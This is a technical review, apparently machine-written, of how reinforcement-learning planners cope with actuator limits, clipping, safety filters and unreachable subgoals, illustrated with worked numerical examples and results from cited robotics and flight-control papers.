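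Ciosek and Whiteson (2018) describe the same problem in *Expected Policy Gradients for Reinforcement Learning*. They treat clipping as part of the environment, as the filtered MDP does, and note that this adds no new bias. But comparing two commands beyond the limit doesn't show whether the mean is too high or too low. Because a Gaussian is unbounded, the policy will eventually sample a useful command, but learning is slow if that command is far out in the tail.

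Their own method adjusts the spread of commands to the shape of the critic. Where the critic has a sharp peak, the planner has found a good command and needs to vary it little. Beyond the limit the critic is flat, so the method widens the spread, which makes the planner more likely to try a command within the limits. But where the critic is completely flat, the spread only returns to a base value chosen by the designer, so a mean that has drifted many times that distance past the limit would still be stuck.

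### Action windup in a simulated space shuttle

Williams and colleagues call this drift "action windup" because the policy's mean keeps growing after it has stopped affecting the machine, as the integral term in a controller does during integral windup. Action windup is worse in one respect, because an integral starts to shrink as soon as the error changes sign, while a policy whose mean is far beyond the limit may get no opposing signal.

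Their remedy is a penalty modelled on anti-windup. With limits of −1 and 1, training minimises the usual loss plus

c · max(|μ| − 0.9, 0)²

The penalty is zero while the mean is well inside the limits, and beyond that range it grows with the square of the excess. With the mean at 3, its slope is 4.2c, so it pulls the mean back strongly where the reward gives almost no signal. During training, the algorithm doubles c if the average penalty term, before multiplying by c, is well above a target of 0.01, and halves c if the term is well below it. For a single command component, a mean of 1 would give a term of 0.01, so the policy can still settle at the limit if that is best.

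They tested the penalty on a simulated space shuttle gliding back to Earth. The shuttle had to travel as far north as possible without overheating and finish at a given height, speed and angle. The planner divided the flight into segments. For each segment, it chose a duration of 2 to 30 seconds and the rates at which the shuttle's vertical and horizontal flight angles should change. A tracking controller then converted these rates into an angle of attack and a bank angle.

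| | With the penalty | Without the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average return over 1,000 flights | 34.67 | 28.65 |
| Latitude reached from the standard starting point | 29.96° | 24.72° |
| Flights that missed the final conditions | 0 | 7 |

For comparison, a conventional optimiser with the full equations of motion reached 32.19° from the standard starting point. A simpler learned planner, which set the two angles directly every two seconds and had no penalty, reached 26.39° with an average return of 29.38. So without the penalty, planning in longer segments was slightly worse than setting the angles directly. Williams and colleagues report that during training the mean drifted past the limit in several parts of the flight and did not return.

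This is direct evidence that drift can do serious damage, but it comes from one task. The 1,000 flights tested a trained policy from different starting conditions, so they don't show how much the results would vary if training were repeated with new random numbers. That variation can matter a great deal in reinforcement learning.

The penalty also covers only the limits on the planner's own output. The simulation separately clips the angle of attack at 45° and the bank angle at 89° in either direction, after the tracking controller one level down has computed them. A requested rate within the planner's permitted range can still push one of these angles to its limit, just as a temperature controller can request a permitted flow that the valve can't deliver. The penalty doesn't account for this lower-level clipping.

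A moving limit causes a similar gap. If heat lowers the vehicle's cap from 1 to 0.6, the penalty still allows a mean of 0.9. This does little harm while the standard deviation is 0.5, because more than a quarter of the commands are below the new cap. But the standard deviation usually shrinks during training, and at 0.1 only about one command in 740 is below the cap.

Rate limits need a different penalty because they restrict the change from one command to the next. In *Action-Increment-Constrained Policy Optimization for Smooth Online Adaptive Critic Flight Control*, Li and van Kampen (2025) penalise these changes in a controller that learns during flight, and derive the permitted step from the actuator's maximum rate. Their algorithm adjusts the weight of the penalty according to how far the commands exceed that step. In simulation, the aircraft oscillated less and tracked its target more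 accurately with the penalty than without it.

### Policies that stay within the limits

Another approach is to use a policy that can't produce a command beyond the limit, commonly by passing the Gaussian sample through the tanh function, which maps every number to a value between −1 and 1. A sample of 1 becomes a command of 0.76, and a sample of 3 becomes 0.995.

Williams and colleagues object that squashing commands with tanh doesn't solve the windup problem, since the input to tanh can still grow without bound and with no further effect. Ciosek and Whiteson recommend squashing as a way to alleviate vanishing gradients when their own method takes too much computation. The delivery vehicle example lends some support to both views. When the reward equals the executed speed and the mean is 3, the correct average update is 0.00003 with clipping and 0.016 with tanh. The update is about 500 times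 larger with tanh because different samples still lead to slightly different speeds. But the signal fades as the mean grows, and training tends to raise the mean whenever the best command is the limit itself, because tanh approaches the limit but never reaches it.

A Beta distribution has lower and upper bounds, which the designer can set to the limits. No part of it can then drift out of range, so it needs no clipping. Chou, Maturana and Scherer proposed it for this purpose in 2017 and reported better performance on several tasks.

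The Beta policy's weakness is at the limits. Fujita and Maeda point out that it has to be nearly deterministic before it often chooses values close to a limit. For example, a Beta distribution with shape parameters 69 and 1 puts half of its commands in the top 1% of the range, but it also puts 99% of them in the top 7%, so the planner rarely tries anything else. A clipped Gaussian is useful when full power is often the right choice, because with its mean at the limit it sends half of its commands there and can spread the other half as widely as the designer likes.

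Liu and colleagues used a Beta policy for a four-legged robot that rides a skateboard. The robot pushes off with its right legs, climbs on, glides and steps down again. Some of its rewards depended on getting its feet into the right places, which rarely happened early in training. They argue that a Gaussian policy responds to such rare rewards by widening its spread, and that clipping turns this into a feedback loop. The update for the standard deviation is proportional to

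A ((v − μ)² − σ²)/σ³

so a successful command far from the mean increases σ. A larger σ produces more commands beyond the limits. The formula counts their full distance from the mean, although the robot executed only the clipped part, and each success therefore widens the spread further.

This loop is separate from the bias that their appendix derives. The bias comes from putting the clipped action, u, into the formula, whereas the loop arises with the unclipped action and can occur even when the update is entirely correct. Suppose a joint earns a reward only when it reaches one of its limits, at −1 or 1, and the mean is 0. The joint then earns the reward on 5% of commands if σ is 0.5, on 32% if σ is 1 and on 62% if σ is 2. Increasing σ always makes the reward more likely. With σ at 2, putting u into the formula would cut the growth in σ to about a ninth of the correct amount.

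On the robot, the Beta policy completed every trial on ceramic floor, on carpet, over a single step and when disturbed, as well as 80% of trials on a slope and 60% on uneven ground. An otherwise identical Gaussian policy failed in all six settings because it commanded torques large enough that they would have triggered the motors' protection. Gaussian policies have worked on many other walking robots, and Liu and colleagues call them mainstream, so the result is best read as a warning about tasks that combine tight limits with rare rewards.

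Bounded policies depend on the designer knowing the limit. If the permitted range is −1 to 1 but a hot motor caps the vehicle at 0.6, all commands between 0.6 and 1 have the same result, with either a Beta distribution or a squashed Gaussian. A planner may again settle in that range, where it learns nothing because varying the command doesn't change the result. The problem is less severe than with an unbounded Gaussian because the mean can't exceed 1, but a narrow spread around 0.9 could still cause it by keeping nearly all commands above 0.6.

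### Keeping the limit out of a learned model

Flight-control engineers encountered a related problem in controllers that learn while they operate. These adaptive controllers have a model of the aircraft and an adaptive element, often a small neural network, that learns to correct the model's errors. They also have a reference model, which describes how the aircraft should respond to a command. The adaptive element trains on the difference between the reference model's response and the aircraft's.

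Adapting to the difference between expected and actual behavior works if the difference comes from an error in the model, such as a wrong weight or a damaged wing. But clipping a command also produces a difference. If the controller keeps adapting after saturation has cut the feedback loop, its unstable parts drift and severe windup follows (Leonessa, 2008).

Suppose the delivery vehicle's controller commands acceleration, and a limiter caps each command at 2 m/s². A heavy load makes the vehicle accelerate by 0.5 m/s² less than the model predicts, so the adaptive element should learn to add 0.5 to each command. If the reference model's target is 3 m/s², the limiter passes 2 and the vehicle accelerates at 1.5, leaving a shortfall of 1.5. The adaptive element raises the command, but the limiter still passes 2, so the shortfall stays the same and the correction keeps growing. If the correction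 has reached 4 by the time the target drops to 1 m/s², the controller commands 5, the limiter passes 2, and the vehicle accelerates at 1.5.

Pseudo-control hedging removes the part of the difference between expected and actual response that the limit causes. The patent *Adaptive Control System Having Hedge Unit and Related Apparatus and Methods* (Johnson and Calise, 2007) describes a unit that computes the expected response with two models, one that includes the limit and one that doesn't. The controller uses the difference between the two results, called the hedge signal, to hold back the reference model.

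In the example, the hedge signal starts at 3 − 2 = 1, so the reference model accelerates at 2 m/s² instead of 3. The vehicle accelerates at 1.5, which is 0.5 less, and that difference equals the error in the model. Once the adaptive element has learned to add 0.5, the command is 3.5 and the hedge signal is 1.5. The reference model then accelerates at 1.5, the same as the vehicle, and the correction stops growing. When someone later asks for 1 m/s², the controller commands 1.5 and the vehicle accelerates at 1.

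*Neural network adaptive control of systems with input saturation* describes the aim as preventing the adaptation law from "seeing" the limit, so that it can adapt correctly even during saturation. The method needs an estimate of what the actuator is doing, and according to the paper, the adaptation law can correct for errors in this estimate. In the example, suppose the cap has dropped to 1.5 m/s² but the hedge unit still assumes 2. The adaptive element then settles at a correction of 1 instead of 0.5. The correction no longer grows without end, but half of it is due to the limiter and will be wrong when the motor cools.

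Schwager and Annaswamy work on an alternative called training signal hedging, which leaves the reference model unchanged and removes the effect of saturation from the error used to train the adaptive element. In the example, the reference model would keep accelerating at 3 m/s², and the controller would subtract 1 from the shortfall before learning from it.

Hedging also works across layers. In *Adaptive control of systems in cascade with saturation* (2010), an upper controller treats the state of the system below it as a virtual actuator, much as a temperature controller treats a flow loop. The hedge signal keeps the upper controller from adapting to the lower system's dynamics. In one version of Johnson and Calise's system, a human operator is in the lower position. A display shows the operator the command the controller has computed, and the operator gives the actual command. Hedging removes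 the effect of the operator's response, so the adaptive element does not adapt to it as if the machine had changed.

Whether a learner should be shielded from its limiter depends on what it is learning. Hedging, which provides this shielding, suits an element that learns to describe the machine, because the limiter doesn't change the weight of the load. A planner that learns to choose a route should not be shielded, because its rewards should include any delay the limiter causes.

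## Should the learner record the action it asked for or the one carried out?

A learning planner improves by training on records of its experience. Each record contains the situation, the action, the reward and the situation that followed. When a limiter changes a command, the designer has to decide whether to record the action the planner requested or the one carried out. If the planner commands the delivery vehicle to drive at 15 m/s and the limiter reduces this to 10 m/s, the reward could be recorded with either speed.

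Published advice seems to conflict. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) states that an algorithm that learns only from its current policy's actions must store the commanded action. Krasowski and colleagues point out that storing the executed action rewards the planner correctly for what happened. Of 13 general-purpose methods in their survey that replace or project unsafe commands, five stored the commanded action, six stored it with a penalty, and two stored the executed action.

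### Four records

Suppose driving at 10 m/s earns 4 points. After a request for 15 m/s, the planner could store any of the following:

| Record | Action stored | Reward stored |
|---|---|---|
| Commanded | 15 | 4 |
| Commanded with penalty | 15 | 4 minus a penalty for the override |
| Executed | 10 | 4 |
| Both | 15 in one record, 10 in another | 4 minus the penalty for 15, and 4 for 10 |

Krasowski and colleagues compared these records on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum upright and holding a drone steady in a vertical plane despite random disturbances. Of the learning algorithms, PPO is on-policy, meaning each update uses only actions the current policy has just produced. TD3, SAC and DQN are off-policy, so they can also learn from old data or another controller's actions. They ran training ten times for each combination.

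On the drone task, with a projecting limiter, the trained planners had these average rewards (closer to zero is better):

| Algorithm | Commanded | Commanded with penalty | Executed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous commands | −0.31 | −0.33 | −0.44 | −0.39 |
| PPO, fixed list of commands | −0.34 | −0.24 | −0.44 | −0.35 |
| TD3 | −0.25 | −0.22 | −0.21 | −0.21 |
| SAC | −0.20 | −0.19 | −0.19 | −0.20 |

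Both versions of PPO did worst when they recorded the executed action. The gap was wider on the pendulum, where continuous PPO with projection scored −1.14 with that record and −0.06 or −0.07 with the others. The choice of record made little difference for the off-policy algorithms. On the pendulum, TD3, SAC and DQN scored between −0.07 and −0.10 with every record.

Putting the limiter's action into PPO's update biases the update, as the previous section explained. It can also leave the planner with little evidence against the commands that trigger the limiter, because the rewards are credited to actions the limiter chose. When the limiter replaced unsafe drone commands with random safe ones, the two versions of PPO trained on executed actions still triggered it on 86% and 82% of steps after training. With the penalty record, the rates were 10% and close to zero.

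Averaged over all five algorithm versions, the penalty record gave the highest reward and the fewest overrides. Krasowski and colleagues therefore recommend it where possible, and the executed record only for off-policy algorithms. They also concluded from the averaged training curves that the executed record helps with projection and hurts with random replacement. But whether the algorithm is on-policy or off-policy seems to matter more than the limiter, since the final scores of PPO, which is on-policy, were poor with the executed record under both limiters.

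### A command that never gets a value

Off-policy algorithms can use either record, but they have to use it consistently. Suppose the planner may request 5, 10 or 15 m/s on the main road, and the limiter caps the speed at 10. Driving at 5 earns 2 points and driving at 10 earns 4. After many trips, the critic has learned these values:

| Command | Critic trained on commanded actions | Critic trained on executed actions |
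|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 2 | 2 |
| 10 m/s | 4 | 4 |
| 15 m/s | 4 | 6 (a guess) |

The vehicle never drives at 15 m/s, so the critic trained on executed actions has no data for that speed. A neural network still outputs a value there, and it may extrapolate to 6 from the two preceding values, 2 and 4.

A planner that uses the commanded values can choose the command with the highest value. Commands of 10 and 15 tie at a predicted 4 points, and either one earns 4. The executed values work just as well if the planner passes each candidate command through the limiter before looking up its value. A command of 15 then becomes 10, which has a value of 4.

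It is a mistake to train on executed actions and then choose among raw commands. The planner picks 15 because it guesses a value of 6 for that command, but it gets 4. It records the result under 10, the action carried out, so the guess for 15 isn't corrected on this trip or any later one.

The mistake is harmless on the main road, because the vehicle ends up driving at the best permitted speed, but it can make the planner choose the worse road at the junction before it. If a side road is worth 5 points, the planner still takes the main road every time because it expects 6, and it gets 4.

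The same error can enter while the critic is training. A critic usually learns by comparing its estimate with a target,

target = r + γ Q(s′, a′)

where Q(s′, a′) is its own estimate for the next action a′ in the next situation s′. If a′ is a raw command of 15, the invented 6 goes into the target and spreads to earlier decisions. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, therefore specify that a critic of executed actions must have its next action projected too.

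Recording only the action carried out is a more serious mistake when the limiter has a fallback. Suppose that any request above 10 m/s stops the vehicle, which earns nothing. The planner requests 15 m/s, the vehicle stops, and the planner records the zero reward under 0 m/s. Because 15 m/s still looks best, the planner requests it again, and the vehicle may never leave. If the planner recorded the requested speed instead, a few trips would bring its estimated value for 15 m/s down towards zero. Storing both speeds would also give the planner the missing data for 15 m/s.

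The two pieces of advice are therefore compatible. A critic trained on commands estimates what happens when the planner issues a given command, while a critic trained on executed actions estimates what happens when the machine carries out a given action. Either is useful as long as the planner uses it to evaluate the kind of action it was trained on.

The choice may depend on how much the planner can learn about the limiter. If the limiter doesn't report the executed action, the planner can store only the command. If it does, but the planner can't check in advance how a command will be clipped, the planner can train a critic on executed actions but can't safely use it to choose commands. A planner with full access to the limiter can record either, and recording the executed action then has an advantage when the cap changes. If the cap rises from 10 m/s to 12, the learned value of driving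 at 10 is still correct, but the learned value of commanding 15 is not, because that command now produces 12. Layered planners face a similar choice when they record subgoals, which the next section covers.

### Many commands, one result

A learning problem remains even when the records are consistent. If the vehicle's forward speed is plotted on the horizontal axis and its sideways speed on the vertical axis, the permitted commands form a square that runs from −10 to 10 on each axis. A projecting limiter moves (12, 5), (15, 5) and (30, 5) all to (10, 5). It moves points beyond the top right corner, such as (12, 14) and (25, 11), to the corner itself at (10, 10).

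Markgraf and colleagues use the term "action aliasing" for cases where several commands are clipped to the same action. A perfect critic of commands gives all of those commands the same value.

The value of each command can be drawn as the height of a surface above the paper. Inside the square, the surface may have hills and slopes. To the right of the square, it is level along every line straight out from the edge, but it can still slope parallel to the edge. Beyond the corner, it is level in every direction.

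Suppose the best command is (6, 5) and the planner currently asks for (15, 8). It can learn from the slope to reduce its sideways speed, but the slope provides no signal to reduce its forward speed. This extends the flat region from the previous section to commands with several components and to permitted regions of any convex shape, meaning one without dents or holes.

Projection has another drawback that does not depend on learning. Krasowski and colleagues found that moving a command only to the edge of the permitted set often left few safe actions at the next step. When their planner issued several unsafe commands in a row, the set quickly became very small. They suggest projecting to a point somewhat inside the edge.

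### In the environment or in the policy

The limiter can be treated as part of the environment or part of the policy. If it is part of the environment, the planner outputs the command v and the critic estimates the value of commands. If it is part of the policy, the planner's output is already the executed action u, and the critic estimates the value of executed actions. The vehicle behaves the same way in both cases, but training can differ.

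The difference matters for algorithms such as TD3, which has a deterministic policy and improves it by following the critic's slope. The slope for a command is

limiter in the environment: dQ/dv

limiter in the policy: (du/dv) × (dQ/du)

Suppose the planner asks for 12 m/s, the cap is 10 and the best speed is 6. Let v be the commanded speed and u the executed speed. With the limiter in the environment, a perfect critic is flat at v = 12, so dQ/dv is zero and the planner gets no gradient. With the limiter in the policy, the critic correctly indicates that going slower than 10 would be better, so dQ/du is not zero. But a small change in the command doesn't change the executed speed, so du/dv is zero and the planner's gradient, (dQ/du)(du/dv), is again zero.

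In practice, a learned critic is rarely perfectly flat, and its errors can leave enough slope for the planner to improve. The limiter's derivative, however, is exactly zero no matter how poor the critic is. Markgraf and colleagues therefore expected aliasing to do more harm when the limiter is part of the policy.

They also prove that the best achievable value is the same in both arrangements, consistent with the earlier theorem about learning through a filter. Training is also the same for one group of algorithms. A2C, a simpler relative of PPO, belongs to this group because it has a random policy and a critic that values situations instead of actions. Its updates depend on the command and the reward, and moving the limiter changes neither. Plain A2C produced identical results in both arrangements in the experiments.

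The arrangements gave different results for TD3. The tasks were balancing a pendulum, steadying a drone, steering a point around three obstacles, and running a building's battery and heat pump. Each version was trained seven times. The table gives mean returns, and closer to zero is again better.

| Task | Limiter in environment | Limiter in policy | In environment, with penalty | In policy, with best remedy |
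|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −10.5 | −13.2 | −7.5 |
| Drone | −49.4 | −66.3 | −42.8 | −44.3 |
| Navigation | −34.2 | −51.3 | −32.7 | −26.1 |
| Building energy | −16.1 | −26.5 | −18.7 | −12.6 |

Without remedies, putting the limiter in the environment worked better than putting it in the policy on every task except the pendulum. Several runs with the limiter in the policy never converged, which is consistent with the analysis of aliasing.

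The remedies all penalise the gap between the command and the executed action, but they apply the penalty in different places. If the limiter is part of the environment, the penalty is subtracted from the reward. If the limiter is part of the policy, a penalty in the reward can't help because du/dv is still zero, so the penalty needs its own gradient with respect to the command. One option is to add the squared gap directly to the training loss, much like the penalty for action windup on the space shuttle. This pulls the command back to the edge of the allowed range but no further. Markgraf and colleagues propose a separate critic that predicts all future penalties from a command. It can also move the command inside the edge if that would avoid later overrides.

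The penalty critic did better than the direct penalty on the pendulum, drone and energy tasks, where safety and good performance mostly coincide. The direct penalty did better in navigation, where an obstacle always lay between the start and the goal, so the best path ran close to the limit.

According to the paper's statistical tests, putting the limiter in the policy with a remedy matched or beat putting it in the environment on all four tasks. The comparison is somewhat generous, because the last two columns show the best of several penalty sizes, chosen after the fact, and the last column had two remedies to choose from. Differentiating through the limiter also made training take about 3.5 to 12.5 times as long. For a designer who doesn't want to tune anything, leaving the limiter in the environment is the safer starting point.

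### What a penalty buys and what it costs

A typical override penalty replaces the reward r by

r − w(v − u)²

where w sets its size. With a cap of 10 m/s, a command of 12 costs 4w and a command of 15 costs 25w. The planner now has a reason to prefer 12 to 15, so the penalty restores the missing slope. A constant penalty for every override would only separate permitted commands from the rest, since 12 and 30 would cost the same. Even so, a constant penalty was enough to improve the results of Krasowski and colleagues. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tried several forms and had the best results with the squared gap.

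A command of exactly 10 m/s incurs no penalty, but a planner that varies its commands at random will sometimes exceed the limit if it aims there. Suppose the reward equals the executed speed and the commands have a standard deviation of 1 m/s. As the penalty weight w rises from 1 to 10 to 100, the best mean command falls from 9.8 to 8.7 to 7.8 m/s.

Penalizing the planner for exceeding a limit it cannot observe can also make it too cautious. Suppose the cap is 10 m/s when the motor is cold and 6 when it is hot, each half the time, and the planner has no temperature reading. Without a penalty, it can always ask for 10, and the limiter will correctly reduce the speed to 6 when the motor is hot. With w = 0.5 and no random variation, its best command is 7 m/s, because asking for more adds more in penalties when the motor is hot than it gains when the motor is cold. The vehicle then drives 3 m/s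 too slowly whenever the motor is cold.

Markgraf and colleagues' results show how much the size of the penalty, set by the weight w, matters. In the pendulum task, A2C had a mean return of −177 without a penalty, −25 with w = 0.5 and −156 with w = 2. TD3's return fell from −11.5 without a penalty to −45.5 with w = 2, although its unpenalised policy had triggered almost no overrides in testing. On the drone task, however, w = 2 was the best choice for TD3 and cut overrides from 194 to 46 per episode.

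The penalty doesn't always reduce overrides. In navigation, A2C's mean return fell from −19.5 without a penalty to −56.1 with w = 2, while overrides rose from 57 per episode to 100. A designer could have noticed the failure from the return alone, but would have been wrong to assume that the penalty kept the planner within its limits.

### Trials on a small drone

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tested penalties on the Crazyflie 2.0, a small quadrotor. The drone had to fly a figure of eight while staying inside a region slightly smaller than the figure, so perfect tracking would have taken it outside that region. Their safety filter predicted the drone's motion over the next 20 steps and changed the command as little as it could.

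If the planner keeps issuing commands that would cross the boundary, such a filter may have to correct them repeatedly. The applied commands then switch rapidly back and forth, which engineers call chattering. The researchers measured chattering by how quickly the applied commands changed over a flight.

They trained PPO with the filter in place and the penalty above, and started every episode from a state that the filter could keep safe. For comparison, they trained PPO without a filter and added one only for the tests. Some of these baselines had a fixed penalty for each limit violation. The simulated results below are averages over five training runs, and the highest possible return is 250.

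| Training | Return with filter | Return after removing filter | Chattering | Training steps that violated limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 | 16.4 | 82.8% |
| No filter, best violation penalty | 210.3 | 222.2 | 4.7 | 67.0% |
| Filter, w = 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 | 9.4 | 0.23% |
| Filter, w = 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 7.5 | 0.22% |
| Filter, w = 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 3.8 | 0.22% |
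| Filter, w = 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 | 3.0 | 0.22% |

Using the filter during training almost eliminated violations. The few that remained occurred because the filter was allowed to relax the limits slightly when it could find no other solution. With the filter on, none of the trained planners violated a limit in the tests.

The best filtered planner earned a 7% higher return than the baseline without a penalty, but only 2% higher than the best baseline, a difference well within the variation between flights. Some of the gain came from the safe starting states, which sped up learning considerably. The comparison between penalty sizes is cleaner because nothing else changed.

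A larger penalty consistently reduced chattering, but beyond w = 1 it also reduced the return. At w = 100 the planner was the smoothest but scored only about as well as one that had never trained with a filter.

The column for flights without the filter shows that planners with a small penalty had relied on it heavily, since they scored 11 or 31 without it. With w = 10 or 100, removing the filter made almost no difference to the return. All the planners still violated some limits without the filter, so a large penalty does not replace it.

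After training the planners in a more detailed simulation, the researchers also flew the real drone five times with each one. Out of a maximum return of 375, the baseline without a penalty scored 263.5, and the planner trained with the filter and w = 1 scored 316.1, with 16% less chattering. But a baseline with a violation penalty scored 311.7 and had less chattering than any of the filtered planners. With w = 10, the filtered planner scored 305.5, below that baseline. On this task, the filter's clearest advantage was fewer violations during training. They took up 6.3% of training steps with w = 1, compared with 14.3% for the baseline with the penalty.

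### Training through the filter without a penalty

In *FAITH* (2026), Zhang and colleagues leave out the penalty and train the planner on the task reward alone, with the filter as part of its environment. They argue that a safety term in the planner's reward can conflict with the task, so that a small weight permits violations and a large one makes the planner overly cautious.

The filter is itself a neural network. A safety critic predicts the worst harm that will follow an action, even if the robot does its best to avoid harm afterwards. The filter then trains to minimise

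(u − v)² + λ · max(predicted harm of u + margin, 0)

A predicted harm of zero or less means that the robot can stay safe. The weight λ starts small and grows during training, so the filter at first leaves commands almost unchanged and gradually gives priority to safety. This expression trains only the filter, so although it resembles an override penalty, the planner can still request an unsafe action if the filtered action is good for the task.

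The method uses both commanded and executed actions. PPO is on-policy, so it trains the planner on fresh commanded actions. The safety critic learns from a large store of old executed actions, which remain valid as the filter changes because they describe what the robot did.

In one simulated test, a humanoid with 29 joints had to walk while avoiding a protected area. The trained system had a safety rate of 99.95% and kept 97% of the return of an unfiltered policy. Zhang and colleagues also demonstrated the policies on a real Unitree G1 humanoid. So good results don't require an override penalty, even with many joints.

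The four comparison methods included PPO with a penalty for harm, but none combined the same filter with a penalty for overrides, so the comparison doesn't show whether adding one would have improved the results further. Without a penalty, the planner also has no direct incentive to stop asking for unsafe actions, which could matter if someone removed the filter.

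## How do learned planners cope with subgoals their controllers cannot reach?

In hierarchical reinforcement learning, a planner sets subgoals for a controller that is still learning, by trial and error, how to reach them. The delivery vehicle's planner might choose a point 60 metres down a warehouse aisle as the place to be in ten seconds, and leave the driving to the controller. If the controller covers only 30 metres in that time, it has in effect clipped the command from 60 metres to 30. As in cascade control, the limit is in the level below the planner, but here the limit is the controller's skill, which changes as the controller learns.

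How far a controller gets towards a subgoal changes as it trains, which makes the planner's old records misleading. Suppose the controller picks one speed for each ten-second leg. Early in training, given a subgoal 60 metres ahead, it drives at 3 m/s and covers only 30 metres. After more training, it drives at 5 m/s towards the same subgoal and covers 50. A planner that still relies on the old record will set a subgoal of 60 metres to reach a turning 30 metres ahead, and the vehicle will overshoot the turning by 20 metres.

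### Rewriting old subgoals

Nachum, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with this by changing the subgoal in the old record. In their method, HIRO, the controller's reward at each step is minus its distance from the subgoal, while the planner's reward comes from the task. The planner learns off-policy, and before it reuses a record, HIRO looks for a subgoal that would make the current controller repeat the recorded actions. It picks the candidate g̃ with the smallest value of

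Σ (a_i − μ(s_i, g̃_i))²

where a_i is the action recorded at step i, s_i the situation, μ the current controller's policy and g̃_i the part of the subgoal still to be covered. There are ten candidates: the original subgoal, the change the robot actually achieved, and eight random draws around that change. Three of them might look like this for the vehicle, which drove at 3 m/s:

| Candidate subgoal | Speed the current controller would choose | Squared difference |
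|---|---|---|
| 60 m (the original) | 5 m/s | 4 |
| 30 m (the distance covered) | 2.5 m/s | 0.25 |
| 37 m (a random draw) | 3.08 m/s | 0.007 |

HIRO chooses 37, so the record becomes "subgoal 37, reached 30". This is nearly accurate, because the current controller would cover about 31 metres if given a subgoal of 37.

Nachum and colleagues tested HIRO on a simulated four-legged robot. Over ten training runs, the best policies reached the end of a maze in 99% of trials. They succeeded in 92% of trials when the robot had to push a block out of its way, and in 66% when it had to push a block into a chasm and walk across. A policy without a hierarchy made almost no progress on these tasks.

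Training on the old subgoals unchanged also worked quite well, but it fell clearly behind in the two tasks with a block. Another variant trained the controller on random subgoals for two million steps and then froze it, so the limit stayed fixed. This variant beat HIRO on a simpler task, collecting apples and avoiding bombs, and Nachum and colleagues take this as a sign that their correction is still imperfect. But freezing hurt performance in the maze and block tasks, because they need different movements at different stages and a frozen controller could no longer learn them.

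The correction is imperfect partly because the current controller may be unable to repeat the old actions under any subgoal. Its path then departs from the recorded one, and the error grows over the leg. *Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* (2023) makes this criticism and instead uses a learned model of the environment to simulate what the current controller would do under each candidate subgoal.

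### Recording the place reached

Levy, Platt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Multi-Level Hierarchies with Hindsight*, use a simpler record. Their method, Hierarchical Actor-Critic, replaces the subgoal with the place the controller reached, so the vehicle's record becomes "subgoal 30, reached 30", as if the controller were perfect. This is inaccurate at first, because the current controller would cover only 25 metres if asked for 30, but it becomes more accurate as the controller improves and never needs rewriting. The planner can therefore learn which places to pass through before the controller can reliably reach them.

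But a planner trained only on these records never learns about subgoals that are out of reach. The vehicle covers at most 100 metres in a leg, so no record contains a subgoal of 300 metres, and the critic may overestimate its value, as with the speed of 15 m/s in the previous section. In this method, a leg scores 0 if it ends at the destination and −1 otherwise. If the destination is 300 metres away, three legs of 100 metres score −2, but the critic might give a single 300-metre subgoal a score of 0, as if the vehicle could reach it in one leg.

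The method therefore tests some subgoals, 30% of them in the experiments. During a test, the controller acts without its usual exploratory randomness. If the controller misses the subgoal, the planner stores an extra record with the original subgoal and a penalty equal to the number of steps allowed. With ten one-second steps, the 300-metre subgoal scores −10, much worse than −2. For a subgoal that the controller can't reach yet but could learn to, the critic settles on a value between the penalty and the value implied by the other records. Tests are relatively rare, so the penalty usually makes the planner prefer reachable routes without ruling the others out.

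When Levy and colleagues removed the subgoal tests from agents with three layers, the planning layers always learned to set unrealistic subgoals, because the critics in those layers gave them high values. Agents penalised for every miss, including misses while the controller was exploring, also did significantly worse. Random variation in the controller's actions makes distant subgoals harder to reach, so these penalties probably pushed the planner towards subgoals that were too close together.

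In their comparison, a two-layer version did significantly better than HIRO on three simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, reaching with an arm and walking to a target. But their method also adds records that treat a place the robot reached as though it had been the destination, which help when rewards are rare. HIRO has no such records, so the comparison doesn't show that recording the place reached is the better correction. Nachum and colleagues had tried a version of HIRO that relabelled each subgoal with a random draw close to the change achieved. It never solved the maze and succeeded in 1% of trials at the chasm. That version had no subgoal tests, so the two papers suggest that recording the outcome needs to be combined with other evidence about what the controller can't do.

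### Planners that propose images

By 2026 many robot planners were large models that propose a subgoal as a picture or a sentence. *Online Self-Training for Co-Adaptation in Hierarchical Diffusion Policies* (Grislain, Kappel and colleagues, 2026) studies a planner that takes a camera image and an instruction and generates a series of images showing what the scene should look like at each step. A separate controller turns the current image and the next target image into arm movements. Both learn from demonstrations, often recorded while a human operates the robot, so the planner may propose scenes that the human could produce but the controller can't. The controller was also trained on real images rather than the ones the planner generates.

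The training method ORCHID runs the planner and controller together, makes several attempts at each task and keeps the first success. The planner then trains on the scenes the controller passed through, and the controller trains on the actions that succeeded when it followed the planner's subgoal images. On ten block-handling tasks, one round raised the success rate from 70% to over 94%. On CALVIN, a simulated benchmark in which a robot gets up to five instructions in a row, three rounds raised the average number completed from 2.69 to 4.28, and a fourth, longer round raised it to 4.52. FLOWER, a pre-trained model about twice the size, completes 4.35.

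Grislain and colleagues retrained each layer on one round of successes, using no more data than in the original demonstrations, and then mixed old and new versions to find out which layer had adapted. The last column gives the difference, in pixel values, between the final image the planner proposed and the one the camera recorded.

| Planner | Controller | Instructions completed | Gap at the last subgoal |
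|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 2.69 | 16.7 |
| New | Old | 2.45 | 14.6 |
| Old | New | 2.86 | 15.6 |
| New | New | 2.89 | 12.8 |

The new planner set subgoals that the old controller could get closer to, but the robot completed fewer tasks. An image doesn't specify everything that matters, such as the angle at which to grasp a block, and the old controller had learned those details from human-style subgoals. A smaller gap between command and outcome therefore doesn't by itself show that the planner has improved. The new controller wasn't better with all subgoals either, since it succeeded 87.6% of the time with correct subgoals taken from demonstrations, compared with 90.0% for the old one.

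With the same amount of data, one round of adaptation added only 0.20 instructions, so most of ORCHID's gain came from further rounds and more data. ORCHID also discards failures, whereas HIRO and Hierarchical Actor-Critic learn from them. It stalls if the robot almost never succeeds at the start.

### Finding the layer at fault

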